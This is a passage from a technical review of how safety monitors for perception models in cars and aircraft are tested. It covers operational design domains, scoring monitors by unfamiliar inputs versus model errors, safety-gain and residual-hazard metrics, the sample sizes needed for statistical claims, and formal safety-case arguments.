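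| RT-DETR, softmax score | 20.8% / 2.9% | 5.1% / 2.3% | 11.8% / 15.4% |
| RT-DETR, energy score | 0.0% / 23.8% | 0.0% / 7.5% | 0.0% / 28.6% |
| RT-DETR, Mahalanobis distance | 22.8% / 0.9% | 6.6% / 0.7% | 25.0% / 0.2% |

In every row, most unknown objects were ignored. No monitor was best throughout. The energy score flagged the most near objects on Faster R-CNN and none on RT-DETR, while the Mahalanobis distance did the reverse.

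The systems flagged near objects more often than far ones, but also mistook them for known classes more often. This is largely because the detectors draw more boxes around objects that resemble the known classes. Once a far object has a box, it can be mistaken for a known class just as often. With the softmax score, Faster R-CNN and YOLOv8 made this mistake for about three quarters of the near objects they boxed and about the same share of the far ones.

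The "farther" results are harder to interpret because they come from different detectors, trained on driving scenes. On average, recall fell from about 14% for near objects to between 3% and 9% for farther ones, depending on the type of monitor. RT-DETR did not follow this pattern. With the Mahalanobis distance, it flagged 6.6% of the far objects and 25.0% of the farther ones.

RT-DETR had also been trained on COCO before the researchers adapted it to Pascal VOC and to driving scenes. COCO has classes for zebras and bears, so the detector had already learned to recognize these "unknown" objects. Checking the test images for known classes does not reveal this overlap, so a tester also has to know what data the detector was trained on earlier.

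Old measures such as AUROC can be high even when unknown recall is low. On the farther photographs from OpenImages, a monitor of Faster R-CNN's internal activations reached an AUROC of 97.7% but an unknown recall of 3.4%. Across all the experiments, though, the old measures were moderately correlated with unknown recall.

The new measures depend on complete labels, because if the monitor flags an unknown object that nobody labelled, the alarm counts as false. The results also depend on the detector's minimum confidence, which the researchers set for the best performance on known classes. A lower setting would produce more boxes, so the monitor could examine more objects.

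### A procedure for building a test set

None of these sources gives a complete procedure for testing a monitor against an ODD, but together they support much of one. For the pedestrian detector, whose ODD is dry roads in daylight, a tester could proceed as follows.

1. Derive the test categories from the limits of the ODD. "Dry" leads to drizzle, heavy rain, snow and hail, and "daylight" leads to dusk and night. This step is an inference. The closest support comes from *Tree-Based Scenario Classification* (2024), which sorts recorded drives by features similar to those in an ODD and so finds scenarios and combinations that are missing. A tester might discover that the recordings include snow and dusk but never both at once.

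2. Include near cases, such as drizzle and early dusk, as well as blizzards. Rozumnyi and colleagues and *FindMeIfYouCan* show for objects that closeness to the known classes changes the result a great deal. Extending this to weather is an inference. Where a limit is gradual, the tester needs a margin, as in the earlier example with visibility, so that images almost exactly on the boundary do not count as misses.

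3. Check every image by hand for overlap. The audits of LARD, ImageNet and the object-detection test all support this, and two independent annotators are better than one. What counts as overlap depends on the monitor's target. A pedestrian in a test of unknown objects is a mistake, but a pedestrian in a snow image belongs there, and the tester should check whether it is really snowing. Discarding unclear images has a price too. Rozumnyi and colleagues had to leave out 38% of their candidates, and a car cannot leave out unclear scenes.

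4. Keep similar images together when dividing the data. Dario and colleagues put all images of a runway into either the training or the validation set, because a random split would have placed near-copies in both. For road data, the equivalent would be to keep each drive together, which is an inference from their example.

5. Report each category separately, and count ignored pedestrians as well as rejected images. The differences between near and far objects support this. If a monitor catches 95% of 900 snow images and 30% of 100 drizzle images, the overall rate is 88.5%, which hides the failure in drizzle.

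6. Keep some categories, perhaps hail and dusk, unseen until the final test. The finding by Dang and colleagues that monitors do worse against threats they were not tuned for supports this. How many categories to hold back, and which, is a matter of judgement. If engineers adjust the monitor after seeing the results, hail and dusk are no longer unseen, and the next final test needs new categories.

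## Should a monitor be judged on spotting unfamiliar inputs or on catching the model's errors?

A tester with a good set of snow, dusk and daylight images still has to decide what the monitor should do with each one. When the pedestrian detector finds an adult in light snow, an alarm is right if the monitor is meant to spot unfamiliar or out-of-domain inputs, but false if it is meant to catch the detector's errors. Researchers disagree about which standard to apply, and the choice affects which monitor looks best.

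### The case for judging by errors

Guérin and colleagues, who advise leaving misclassified images out of a monitor's training data, argue in the same paper that evaluators should judge a monitor only on whether it catches the model's errors. A perfect monitor would then accept exactly the inputs in the model's scope, meaning those the model handles correctly. The paper treats the detection of unfamiliar inputs as a proxy for this task, based on the belief that a network is reliable on inputs like its training data and on little else. Testers don't need the proxy, because they can run the model on labelled images and count its errors directly.

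The proxy also lacks a sharp definition. One of their networks classified 93.7% of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly. When they brightened the photographs by factors of 2, 3 and 4, accuracy fell to 80.4%, 55.2% and 37.9%. None of these steps marks the point where the images leave the training distribution. At a factor of 2 the images look different, but the network still classifies four out of five correctly. Some of the brightest images are so washed out that one may doubt whether "dog" is still the right label. This doubt affects the error standard too, because without a clear label it is unclear whether the network has made an error.

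Geometry does not settle which inputs count as unfamiliar either. Guérin and colleagues cite a finding that, in spaces with as many dimensions as images have, new points almost never fall inside the convex hull of the training data. If every input outside the hull counted as unfamiliar, so would almost all ordinary test images.

The labels can also be wrong. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a benchmark that included a class from the training data among its "unfamiliar" images. The AUROC was 0.326, worse than guessing, and rose to 0.911 after the correction.

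Even with a perfect definition of "unfamiliar", the unfamiliar inputs would differ from the inputs the model gets wrong. A monitor that checks only for unfamiliarity therefore makes the system less available and still misses some errors. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022) similarly argues that, for most applications, it is unrealistic to assume that all failures come from new content rather than from covariate shifts such as blur or fog.

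### What a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs misses

To see how much the difference matters, Guérin and colleagues simulated a detector that flags every unfamiliar image and no familiar ones. This is easy in a test because the tester knows where each image came from. They then scored the detector on how well it caught the model's errors.

They did this in the same 54 scenarios as in their experiment with misclassified training images. Each scenario pairs one of two networks with one of 27 sets of unfamiliar inputs. Nine of the sets contain new classes, nine contain altered images and nine contain adversarial attacks.

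On new classes, the perfect detector's median recall was below 0.93, so in most cases it missed more than 7% of the model's errors, all of them on familiar images. It raised no false alarms, because the model cannot correctly label a class it doesn't have. On altered images and attacks, it missed a larger share of the errors and rejected many correct answers.

The recall depends heavily on how many unfamiliar images the tester puts in. If a share $\pi$ of inputs is unfamiliar, and the model is wrong on a share $e_{\text{out}}$ of these and $e_{\text{in}}$ of the familiar ones, then

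$$\text{recall} = \frac{\pi\, e_{\text{out}}}{\pi\, e_{\text{out}} + (1-\pi)\, e_{\text{in}}}.$$

The CIFAR-10 network was wrong on 6.3% of familiar images. If half of all inputs show new classes, the perfect detector catches 94% of the errors. It catches 64% if one input in ten shows a new class, and only 14% if one in a hundred does. On a road where unknown objects are rare, most of the model's errors would therefore occur on ordinary scenes, and the published median overstates the detector's performance there.

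By the same calculation, the perfect detector catches 88% of the errors in an even mixture of the original photographs and those brightened by a factor of 3. But more than half of its alarms are false, because the network is still right on 55% of the brightened images.

Guérin and colleagues also compared six real monitors across the 54 scenarios: the Mahalanobis distance, clustered boxes, the softmax and energy scores, and versions of those two scores with ReAct, which caps unusually large activations first. In statistical comparisons, the boxes clearly had the highest recall when the monitors were scored on catching errors, but not when they were scored on spotting unfamiliar inputs. The benefit of ReAct was also clearest when the monitors were scored on errors. A manufacturer that chose a monitor from a table of OOD results could therefore pick the wrong one for catching errors.

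These experiments used classifiers, small photographs and thresholds chosen to maximize the F1 score, so the rankings may not carry over to a pedestrian detector. But the argument does not depend on the rankings, because even a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs misses any errors the model makes on familiar images.

### A score that answers a different question

Guérin and colleagues object to judging a monitor on how well it spots unfamiliar inputs. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) criticizes the detection methods, arguing that a classifier's activations and confidence can't reliably show whether an input comes from a different distribution, because the classifier only had to learn what separates its own classes.

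In one experiment, a network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was shown dogs. The Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than guessing. Training had not required the network to distinguish dogs from cats, so the two produced similar activations.

To estimate the most that activations could reveal, they trained a simple classifier on activations from both familiar and unfamiliar images. Even this "oracle" could not cleanly separate the harder unfamiliar sets from the familiar images. They also restricted the Mahalanobis distance to the directions in activation space that best revealed one particular unfamiliar set, which raised its AUROC by more than ten points on average. But on one network, the directions that suited one set made the monitor much worse on others. Engineers can thus use out-of-domain data to find which features reveal a known threat, but doing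 so may weaken the monitor against an unknown one.

Confidence scores have a different fault. A classifier may give a low score to an ordinary image that could show either of two known classes, and a high score to a kind of object that was absent from its training data. Both are failures if the monitor is meant to detect unfamiliar inputs. If it is meant to catch errors, a low score on the ambiguous image is what it needs, since the model is likely to be wrong there. The criticism by Li and colleagues is therefore partly a reason to use confidence scores for catching errors and to detect unfamiliar inputs by other means.

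They extend the criticism to outlier exposure, which they say does not fix the mismatch. That may be right in principle, but outlier exposure can still be useful despite the mismatch, since it improved detection of new kinds of outlier in several of the experiments described earlier.

### The case for judging by the domain

Azeem and colleagues take the opposing view, writing that the network's answer on an OOD input is unreliable "no matter its confidence". This claim is too strong for unfamiliar inputs in general, given the brightened photographs, but it is much more convincing for inputs outside the ODD.

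According to Christensen and colleagues, the ODD is the foundation for both design and verification. Outside it, nobody has shown how often the detector is right. If light snow is outside the ODD and the detector finds an adult in it, the detector may work well in light snow, or it may have succeeded only because this adult wore a dark coat. Under an error-based score, the monitor gets credit for accepting the detection in either case. But if the dark coat made the difference, the detector may miss the next adult, who wears a white one.

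A correct detection also doesn't make the whole system safe. The manufacturer may have designed the braking for dry roads, and on snow the car would need much longer to stop for a pedestrian it had detected correctly.

Engineers can also check a written domain with simple rules, which Dario and colleagues think can be certified. These rules stay valid when engineers retrain the detector, whereas they have to redo an error-based test.

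*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) also treats the boundary separately. It covers the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, and its performance requirements have separate headings for driving at the boundaries of the ODD, for critical traffic and for failures.

Detecting unfamiliar inputs also helps with maintenance, even while the model is still right. Hodge and colleagues want monitors to detect both sudden changes, such as a lighting failure in a warehouse where a robot works, and slow ones, such as plants growing around an agricultural robot. Unlike a monitor that detects only errors, one that detects these changes can prompt engineers to retrain the model and revise the safety case before errors become common.

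### Correct outputs outside the ODD

Both sides want the monitor to accept correct outputs inside the ODD and reject wrong outputs anywhere. Cheng and colleagues count every accepted out-of-domain input as a mistake, but they also require an alarm whenever the model is uncertain. The two sides disagree about whether a monitor is at fault for rejecting correct outputs outside the ODD.

Suppose snow is outside the operational design domain (ODD), and a monitor rejects 1,000 snow images, 700 of which the detector got right. If the monitor is judged on catching the detector's errors, it caught 300 and raised 700 false alarms, but all 1,000 rejections are correct if it is judged on spotting inputs from outside the ODD.

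For a car in service, the second score seems better. A manufacturer with no evidence that the detector works in snow has no good reason to use the 700 correct outputs, and the car cannot tell them from the 300 wrong ones. But if the manufacturer tests the detector in light snow and finds that it works well, it can extend the ODD to include light snow. From then on, rejecting a correct detection in those conditions is a fault.

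Guérin and colleagues suggest a definition that would fit this procedure, in which a set of images is OOD if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen limit. The photographs brightened by a factor of 2 would be OOD with a limit of 90% but not with a limit of 75%. They note that "OOD" then describes a whole set of images in relation to a particular model, which is different from the problem most researchers study. For weather, this definition is a sensible way to decide where an ODD should end, because conditions such as light snow are sets of images.

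The argument from missing evidence is weaker for unfamiliar inputs inside the ODD. The system is supposed to handle a person in a carnival costume on a dry afternoon. If the detector finds that person and the monitor rejects the detection, the car brakes or hands over control in conditions where the manufacturer promised it would work. An engineer may accept this as a precaution, but has to count it against the monitor. So a monitor that checks whether the car is inside the ODD should be judged against the written domain, while one that checks the model within the ODD should be judged on catching the model's errors.

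### Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost

Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures for comparing monitors of any kind. In their simplest form, the measures count what happens to $n$ labelled inputs. Let $f(x)$ be the model's answer and $y$ the right one, let $m(x) = 1$ if the monitor raises an alarm and 0 if it accepts, and let $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ be 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise:

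$$\text{SG} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x_i) \ne y_i,\ m(x_i) = 1\bigr]$$

$$\text{RH} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x_i) \ne y_i,\ m(x_i) = 0\bigr]$$

$$\text{AC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\bigl[f(x_i) = y_i,\ m(x_i) = 1\bigr]$$

The safety gain (SG) is the share of inputs on which the monitor caught a model error. The residual hazard (RH) is the share on which it missed one, and the availability cost (AC) is the share on which it rejected a correct output. SG and RH add up to the model's error rate.

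Safety gain (SG), residual hazard (RH) and availability cost (AC) are all shares of all inputs, so they have to be converted to show how well a monitor separates errors from correct outputs. The share of errors caught is $\text{SG}/(\text{SG}+\text{RH})$, and the share of correct outputs rejected is $\text{AC}/(1-\text{SG}-\text{RH})$. In one experiment in the metrics paper, a monitor of a classifier's activations had a safety gain of 0.074, a residual hazard of 0.251 and an availability cost of 0.154. It therefore caught 23% of the errors and rejected 23% of the correct outputs, which is what a monitor that raised alarms at random at the same rate would be expected to do.

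A second monitor in that experiment used an autoencoder, a network trained to compress and reconstruct images, and had no connection to the classifier. It caught 57% of the errors and rejected 45% of the correct answers. The researchers also scored both monitors on spotting images with altered brightness, and on that task the autoencoder's safety gain was much higher than the other monitor's. They did not call either way of scoring better, and asked evaluators to choose one that matches the system's purpose.

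### Weighing outcomes by their consequences

The simple formulas treat every error as equally bad. But a car that mistakes a 30 limit for a 20 limit is a nuisance, while one that mistakes a stop sign for a 30 limit could kill someone. Missing a pedestrian on the pavement also matters less than missing one in front of the car.

The general version therefore replaces the counts with "returns", which add up the consequences of an output over the following moments. $R^S$ is the safety return, which falls if there is a collision, for example. $R^M$ is the mission return, which rises as the system does its job. With $f^*$ for a perfect model and $(f, m)$ for the model with its monitor, and with averages over all the situations the system may meet,

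$$\text{SG} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^S_{(f,m)} - R^S_f\bigr]$$

$$\text{RH} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^S_{f^*} - R^S_{(f,m)}\bigr]$$

$$\text{AC} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[R^M_f - R^M_{(f,m)}\bigr]$$

The simple formulas follow if each accepted error lowers safety by one unit, each rejected correct output lowers mission performance by one unit, and nothing else counts. Scoring a monitor on spotting unfamiliar inputs also fits the scheme, and amounts to assuming that every unfamiliar input is dangerous and every familiar one safe, whatever the model does with them.

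Guerin and colleagues tried the general version in a driving simulator. A pedestrian stepped out between parked cars, and the car's emergency brake relied on a pedestrian detector. The monitor raised an alarm if the image had too little contrast or if detection boxes appeared too suddenly, and any alarm triggered the brake. They ran the scene 53 times with faults such as smoke, sun flare and missing pixels in the camera image.

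| What counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection errors | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Accidents and driving time | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor did well on detection errors, catching about three quarters of them while rejecting few correct outputs. But 15% of the runs without the monitor ended in an accident, and it prevented only half of these. The car also lost 80% of its driving time, because a single false alarm stopped it for the rest of the run. A real car could drive on after a few seconds, so 80% overstates the loss, but a false alarm would still stop it in traffic.

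False alarms can also be dangerous. In another experiment, a drone must make an emergency landing in a city. A neural network proposes landing zones free of roads and buildings, and the monitor re-examines each zone at a higher resolution. If the monitor rejects them all, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80% of the hazard when measured by the number of unsafe zones it caught, but only about a third when measured by the safety of the place where the drone would come down. The second figure is lower because the monitor sometimes rejected a good zone when no other was available. In some cases the safety gain was negative, which the simple formula does not allow.

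This is another reason to consider what happens after an alarm. Rejecting a correct out-of-domain output is a reasonable precaution if the car can pull over safely, but for the drone, the same alarm may do more harm than the error it was meant to prevent.

### Three monitors for a runway detector

Dario and colleagues applied the simple measures to vision-based landing, with one monitor for each of the three targets. They trained a small object detector, YOLOv5-n, to find runways using 6,410 synthetic images of 22 runways. They tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways, with one runway in each image. An image counted as an error if the detector missed the runway or drew a box that did not match it.

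- The ODD monitor checked the aircraft's position and attitude against the approach cone.
- The OOD monitor measured four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, amount of edge detail, and entropy, which is higher when the pixel values vary more. It raised an alarm if any of them was extreme compared with the training images.
- The OMS monitor compared the activations in the detector's last layer with clustered boxes around those from correct training detections.

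They connected the monitors in series, so an image had to pass all of them. The first three columns of figures in the table are theirs, and the other three are derived from those.

| Monitors | SG | RH | AC | Errors caught | Correct outputs rejected | Error rate on accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| ODD | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 23% | 20% | 19.6% |
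| OOD | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 20% | 19% | 19.9% |
| OMS | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 20% | 8% | 18.1% |
| ODD and OOD | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.275 | 37% | 34% | 19.5% |
| ODD and OMS | 0.074 | 0.127 | 0.203 | 37% | 25% | 17.6% |
| OOD and OMS | 0.071 | 0.131 | 0.202 | 35% | 25% | 18.0% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 48% | 39% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut the residual hazard from 0.202 to 0.105, almost by half. The price was $0.311/0.798 \approx 39\%$ of the correct outputs.

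Dario and colleagues conclude that the three types of monitor complement each other, because their combined gain is nearly the sum of their separate gains. This is partly because any monitors that reject different images catch more errors together than alone, even if they choose the images at random. The three together rejected 41% of the images and caught 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting the same number of images at random would have caught 41%.

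On these ordinary images, only the OMS monitor was much better than chance at finding errors. The ODD and OOD monitors rejected correct and incorrect outputs at nearly the same rate, and adding the OOD monitor to the other two barely changed the error rate on accepted images.

However, the ODD monitor's rejections should not count as false alarms, because it correctly rejected images from outside the approach cone. Without them, the false-alarm rate covers only correct outputs inside the cone, which make up 63.9% of all images. The other two monitors rejected some of these outputs, amounting to 15.2% of all images, so the rate is 24% instead of 39%. Both rates are far too high for an aircraft.

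### The same monitors under noise, blur and fog

In a second experiment, Dario and colleagues tested the OOD and OMS monitors on altered copies of the test images. The ODD monitor could not detect the alterations because they left the recorded position and attitude unchanged. The table shows the two monitors' results at the highest severity, converted into shares of the wrong and the correct outputs.

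| Alteration | OOD: errors caught | OOD: correct outputs rejected | OMS: errors caught | OMS: correct outputs rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 100% | 100% | 34% | 25% |
| Defocus blur | 100% | 100% | 21% | 40% |
| Fog | 96% | 94% | 27% | 13% |
| Frosted blur | 70% | 73% | 20% | 18% |
| Gaussian noise | 100% | 100% | 6% | 46% |

On the strongest noise, the OOD monitor caught every error because it rejected every image. In every row, it rejected similar shares of wrong and correct outputs. It responded to the alteration, regardless of whether the detector's output was correct.

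How well the monitor performed in severe fog depends heavily on the standard. It rejected about 95% of the foggy images. The written ODD excludes fog, so by that standard the monitor missed only about 5%. But the detector was right on 71% of the foggy images, so by the error standard the monitor wrongly rejected nearly all of the detector's correct outputs. Dario and colleagues accept this as a precaution, arguing that such conditions are rare. This seems fair for fog, since the aircraft was never supposed to land in it. It is less clear for mild blur from a slightly misadjusted camera, which can last for a whole flight and does not violate the written ODD.

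The OMS monitor did badly on noise, where it was far more likely to reject a correct output than a wrong one. This is probably because it only examines activations for boxes that the detector draws. If noise hides the runway completely, the detector draws no box and the monitor has nothing to check, while a faint but correct detection produces unusual activations and triggers an alarm. If so, the system could partly fix the problem by raising an alarm whenever the detector finds no runway, since the ODD requires the whole runway to be visible.

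Dario and colleagues chose simple monitors to illustrate the three types, so better monitors of each type might perform much better. The OOD monitor checked each property separately and rejected 19% of the unaltered test images, perhaps because 22 training runways are too few to show how runways vary. The test also left out the real footage in the data set and treated each image on its own, although the same runway stays in view for minutes during an approach. A box slightly too large counted as much as a missed runway. The general version of the measures could distinguish the two, but evaluators would first need a model of how the aircraft responds. Dario and colleagues consider the availability too low for a safety-critical system.

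### Checking which features support a prediction

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (May 2026), Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues propose checking for a reason to trust an output instead of a sign that it is wrong. They say EASA's guidance distinguishes three things to monitor at runtime: the input, the output, and the model's internal "situation representation". They set out to monitor the third in a network that locates the four corners of a runway.

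1. The network divides an image into 256 patches and describes each by 384 numbers. Valentin and colleagues searched for 512 directions in this space, which they call atoms, such that a combination of only eight closely reproduces the description of a patch.
2. They sorted the atoms into "contentful" and "stylistic" ones. Their images came from four sources, including a flight simulator and Bing Maps, which show runways in different visual styles. For each atom they divided the standard deviation of its activation rate across the sources by the mean. An atom active on 9%, 10%, 10% and 11% of patches gets a value of about 0.07, and one active on 37%, 1%, 1% and 1% gets about 1.6. They called the half with the lower values contentful, since these atoms probably respond to something all the sources share, such as runway edges.
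3. They trained a small classifier to judge from the active atoms whether the image supports a prediction.

With $a_j = 1$ if atom $j$ is active and 0 otherwise, the classifier computes

$$p = \sigma\Bigl(b + \sum_{j=1}^{512} \beta_j a_j\Bigr), \qquad b \le 0,\ \beta_j \ge 0,$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns the sum into a number between 0 and 1. The limits on $b$ and $\beta_j$ mean that the monitor distrusts an image by default, and each active atom can only raise its trust. A penalty on the weights sets most of them to zero.

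Contentful atoms accounted for about 82% of the network's reliance, measured by its final-layer weights and each atom's strength. The monitor reached an AUROC of 0.96 with only 34 atoms, 78% of which were contentful, compared with the 50% expected from a random choice. An engineer or a certification authority can look at the patches that activate each atom and see that many show threshold markings or the edge of the tarmac. No other monitor described here gives such a readable reason for an alarm.

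However, the AUROC measures performance on an easier task than catching errors. The images to reject were crops from the same photographs with all four runway corners outside the frame. Valentin and colleagues call such inputs "out-of-model-scope", meaning that they lack the features the network relies on. Guérin and colleagues use the same term to mean that the model's answer is wrong. Under the ODD that Dario and colleagues used, a picture without a runway is out-of-domain, so the test shows how well the monitor detects one kind of ODD violation. The monitor was also trained on examples of that violation.

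The reliance figure does not predict accuracy either. A second network, trained from scratch, relied on contentful atoms almost as much (80%), but its median error on test images was 3.2 pixels, compared with 1.9 for the first. Valentin and colleagues acknowledge this. They also acknowledge that the sorting could go wrong if all four sources share a feature such as clear skies, because atoms that respond to that feature would then count as contentful.

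During landing, the runway may be less than ten pixels wide in the image, and a corner error of more than two pixels can shift the aircraft's estimated position by hundreds of metres. All the contentful atoms may be active even when a corner is three pixels off. To judge the monitor by errors, testers would have to take images with the runway in view and measure whether the trust it assigns falls when the model misplaces the corners.

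## How much evidence does a safety claim for a monitor need?

To claim with 95% confidence that a monitor accepts fewer than 1% of out-of-domain inputs, a manufacturer needs at least 299 independent trials in which the monitor rejects every such input. Cheng and colleagues recommend statistical tests of this kind because such claims are hard to prove formally for machine-learned components.

### Counting trials without a miss

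If a monitor's true miss rate is $p$, it gets through $n$ independent trials without a miss with probability $(1-p)^n$. Testers want a monitor with a miss rate of 1% or more to pass at most 5% of the time, so they need

$$(1-p)^n \le 0.05, \qquad\text{or}\qquad n \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1-p)}.$$

For $p = 0.01$ the fraction is 298.1, which gives 299 trials. For $p = 0.001$ it is 2,994.2, which gives 2,995. Since $\ln 0.05$ is about −3, $n$ trials without a miss support a limit of about $3/n$.

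One miss in 299 trials raises the 95% upper limit on the miss rate from 1% to about 1.6%. A test that allows one miss needs 473 trials to support a limit of 1% and about 4,740 to support 0.1%.

Testers have to choose between these plans in advance. If they start with 299 trials, see one miss and then extend the test to 473, a monitor with a true miss rate of exactly 1% has two chances to pass. It passes 7.6% of the time, so the confidence is no longer 95%.

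A good monitor can also fail a test that allows no misses. If its true miss rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of completing 299 trials without a miss, and even at 0.1% the chance is only 74%. A manufacturer therefore needs either a monitor with a miss rate well below the claimed one or a larger test that allows a few misses.

For many of the monitors described so far, sample size is not the main obstacle. PLUM accepted 24% of unknown objects in its test on driving scenes. At that rate, a monitor would have a 0.4% chance of rejecting 20 unknown objects in a row.

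### What counts as one trial

A car that records ten images a second collects 300 images in half a minute of snow. If the monitor rejects all of them, it still has not passed a 299-trial test, because the images show the same street in the same snow through the same camera. A monitor that rejects the first image will probably reject the rest.

A standard correction for clustered samples shows the size of the problem. If each drive supplies $m$ images, and the results within a drive have a correlation of $\rho$, then $n$ images are worth roughly

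$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent trials. With 100 drives of 300 images each and an invented correlation of 0.5, the 30,000 images are worth about 199 trials. Testers rarely know $\rho$ in advance, so it is safer to count each drive into snow as one trial. Even then, a hundred drives through the same storm may not be independent.

The limit also holds only for the mix of conditions the testers sampled. If they tested mostly in heavy snow, a claim of "below 1%" may be false for a car sold in a drizzly city.

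To support a limit of 1% for each of five conditions, testers need 299 trials per condition, or 1,495 in all. If they want 95% confidence that all five claims hold, they can test each at 99% confidence, which takes 459 trials per condition, or 2,295 in all. Trials in these five conditions can't give a limit for a sixth, however many are run. Conformal limits on false alarms also apply only to the population sampled, but in-domain data are much easier to collect.

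Even a year of fleet recordings, which Cheng and colleagues suggest as the population, may include few drives in hail.

### From a miss rate to a risk

A missed snow image does no harm if the detector finds the pedestrian anyway. For a safety case, the relevant event is an error that the monitor fails to catch, and outside the ODD its probability has three factors:

$$P(\text{outside}) \times P(\text{error} \mid \text{outside}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{error, outside}).$$

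The following numbers are invented. In a million encounters with pedestrians, the car is outside its ODD in 10,000. The detector misses the pedestrian in 1,000 of those, and the monitor accepts 1% of these errors. That leaves 10 undetected errors per million encounters.

The last factor is easy to get wrong because a 1% miss rate measured in blizzards may not apply to drizzle and dusk. Suppose half of the 1,000 errors occur in those milder conditions, and the monitor misses 40% of them and 1% of the rest. It then misses $500 \times 0.01 + 500 \times 0.4 = 205$ errors, about twenty times the estimate of 10.

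Testers may also have measured the miss rate on all out-of-domain encounters instead of on the detector's errors. A rate of 1% then means that the monitor accepts 100 of the 10,000. If its misses have nothing to do with the detector's errors, about 10 of the 100 will coincide with an error. But if the two share a weakness, say for white coats against snow, all 100 might. Without evidence about the overlap, engineers can still use a limit that needs no independence:

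$$P(\text{error and missed} \mid \text{outside}) \le \min\bigl\{P(\text{error} \mid \text{outside}),\ P(\text{missed} \mid \text{outside})\bigr\}.$$

In the example this allows up to 100 undetected errors per million encounters, ten times as many as independence would suggest.

Measuring the miss rate on errors alone avoids the assumption but takes more data. If the detector errs in one out-of-domain encounter in ten, testers need about 2,990 labelled encounters to collect 299 errors. If the monitor catches them all, undetected errors occur in fewer than about $0.1 \times 0.01 = 0.1\%$ of out-of-domain encounters. A direct test of 2,995 encounters without an undetected error supports the same limit, so splitting the risk into factors saves no trials in this case. Splitting does save trials if engineers already know one factor from other data, such as the share of driving time in snow. If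 they estimate all three factors with 95% confidence each, they can guarantee only 85% confidence in the product of the three.

The total risk also includes the risk inside the ODD. If the detector overlooks one pedestrian in 1,000 there and the monitor catches half of these errors, about 495 uncaught errors per million encounters remain. With these numbers, a better monitor for snow would hardly change the total.

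Testing alone falls far short of demonstrating the strictest safety targets, such as those in aviation. Valentin and colleagues cite a limit of $10^{-9}$ catastrophic failure conditions per flight hour for transport aircraft. If, again with invented numbers, there is one landing per flight hour, 1% of landings are outside the ODD, the runway detector is wrong in 20% of those, and every undetected error causes a catastrophe, then the monitor may miss at most one error in two million. To show this by testing alone, the monitor would have to catch about six million independent detector errors without a miss.

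Nobody will collect that many, so engineers have to make the other factors smaller or add further protection, such as a pilot or an independent position check. Each addition could again share weaknesses with the rest of the system. Valentin and colleagues also cite DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, according to which testing cannot show that errors are absent.

### Joining the evidence into one argument

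A test result supports a safety claim only when combined with other premises, such as that the test drives resemble those the car will make. Engineers usually set out these premises in a diagram that links each piece of evidence to the claim it supports. Cheng, Schuster and Burton (2021), in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures*, translated such a diagram into formal logic to check whether the conclusion followed.

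Their example is a pedestrian detector whose boxes are sometimes too small. They call a detection safe if the predicted box contains the whole pedestrian, because a car that never enters the box then cannot hit the person. The usual overlap ratio can be misleading because a box that cuts off an arm may score above 0.5, while a much larger box that contains the whole pedestrian may score below it.

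As a remedy, they enlarge every predicted box by the largest factors that any box in the training data needed, in their illustration 1.9 times the width and 1.2 times the height. They then wanted to conclude that the enlarged boxes cover every pedestrian in the ODD. Their first argument had two premises:

1. The training data faithfully represent the ODD.
2. On the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the labelled boxes.

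The conclusion did not follow from the first two premises, because a label is a rectangle that a person drew, and it might cut off part of the pedestrian. The proof needed a third premise, that every label in the training data contains the whole pedestrian. It also needed the mathematical rule that if A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C. With these additions, the conclusion was derived in a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a proof.

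The proof shows that the conclusion follows from the premises, but the premises may still be false. Cheng and colleagues state the first premise very strongly, assuming that any behaviour that holds throughout the training data also holds throughout the ODD. No real data set guarantees that. Engineers can support weaker premises with statistics, but the conclusion would then hold with some error rate rather than always.

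Engineers can also assign a degree of confidence to each premise and combine them. Many use Dempster-Shafer theory, a generalisation of probability in which part of the belief can remain uncommitted. An assessor might assign 0.7 to "the labels are right" and leave the other 0.3 uncommitted, so that it doesn't count as evidence that the labels are wrong. *A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (2015) uses the theory to find the weak points of a safety case, and separates doubts about whether evidence is appropriate from doubts about whether it is trustworthy. In the snow test, the evidence might be less appropriate because all the drives were in one region, and less trustworthy because some labels were wrong.

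Cheng and colleagues show how such a calculation can mislead. A combination rule may give 100% confidence in the conclusion when there is 100% confidence in both of the original premises, even though the conclusion does not follow without the premise about labels. They therefore treat any combined figure as an upper limit, at least until someone has checked the logic. In *Towards Rigorous Design of OoD Detectors*, Cheng and colleagues recommend that the case for a monitor include both statistical confidence in each piece of evidence and a logical argument that connects the pieces.

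*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) shows how test counts can be used in a safety argument. In its example, a traffic cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. The method divides each of these counts, and a constant of 2, by their total of 2,442. This gives a belief of 0.9558, a disbelief of 0.0434 and an uncertainty of 0.0008.

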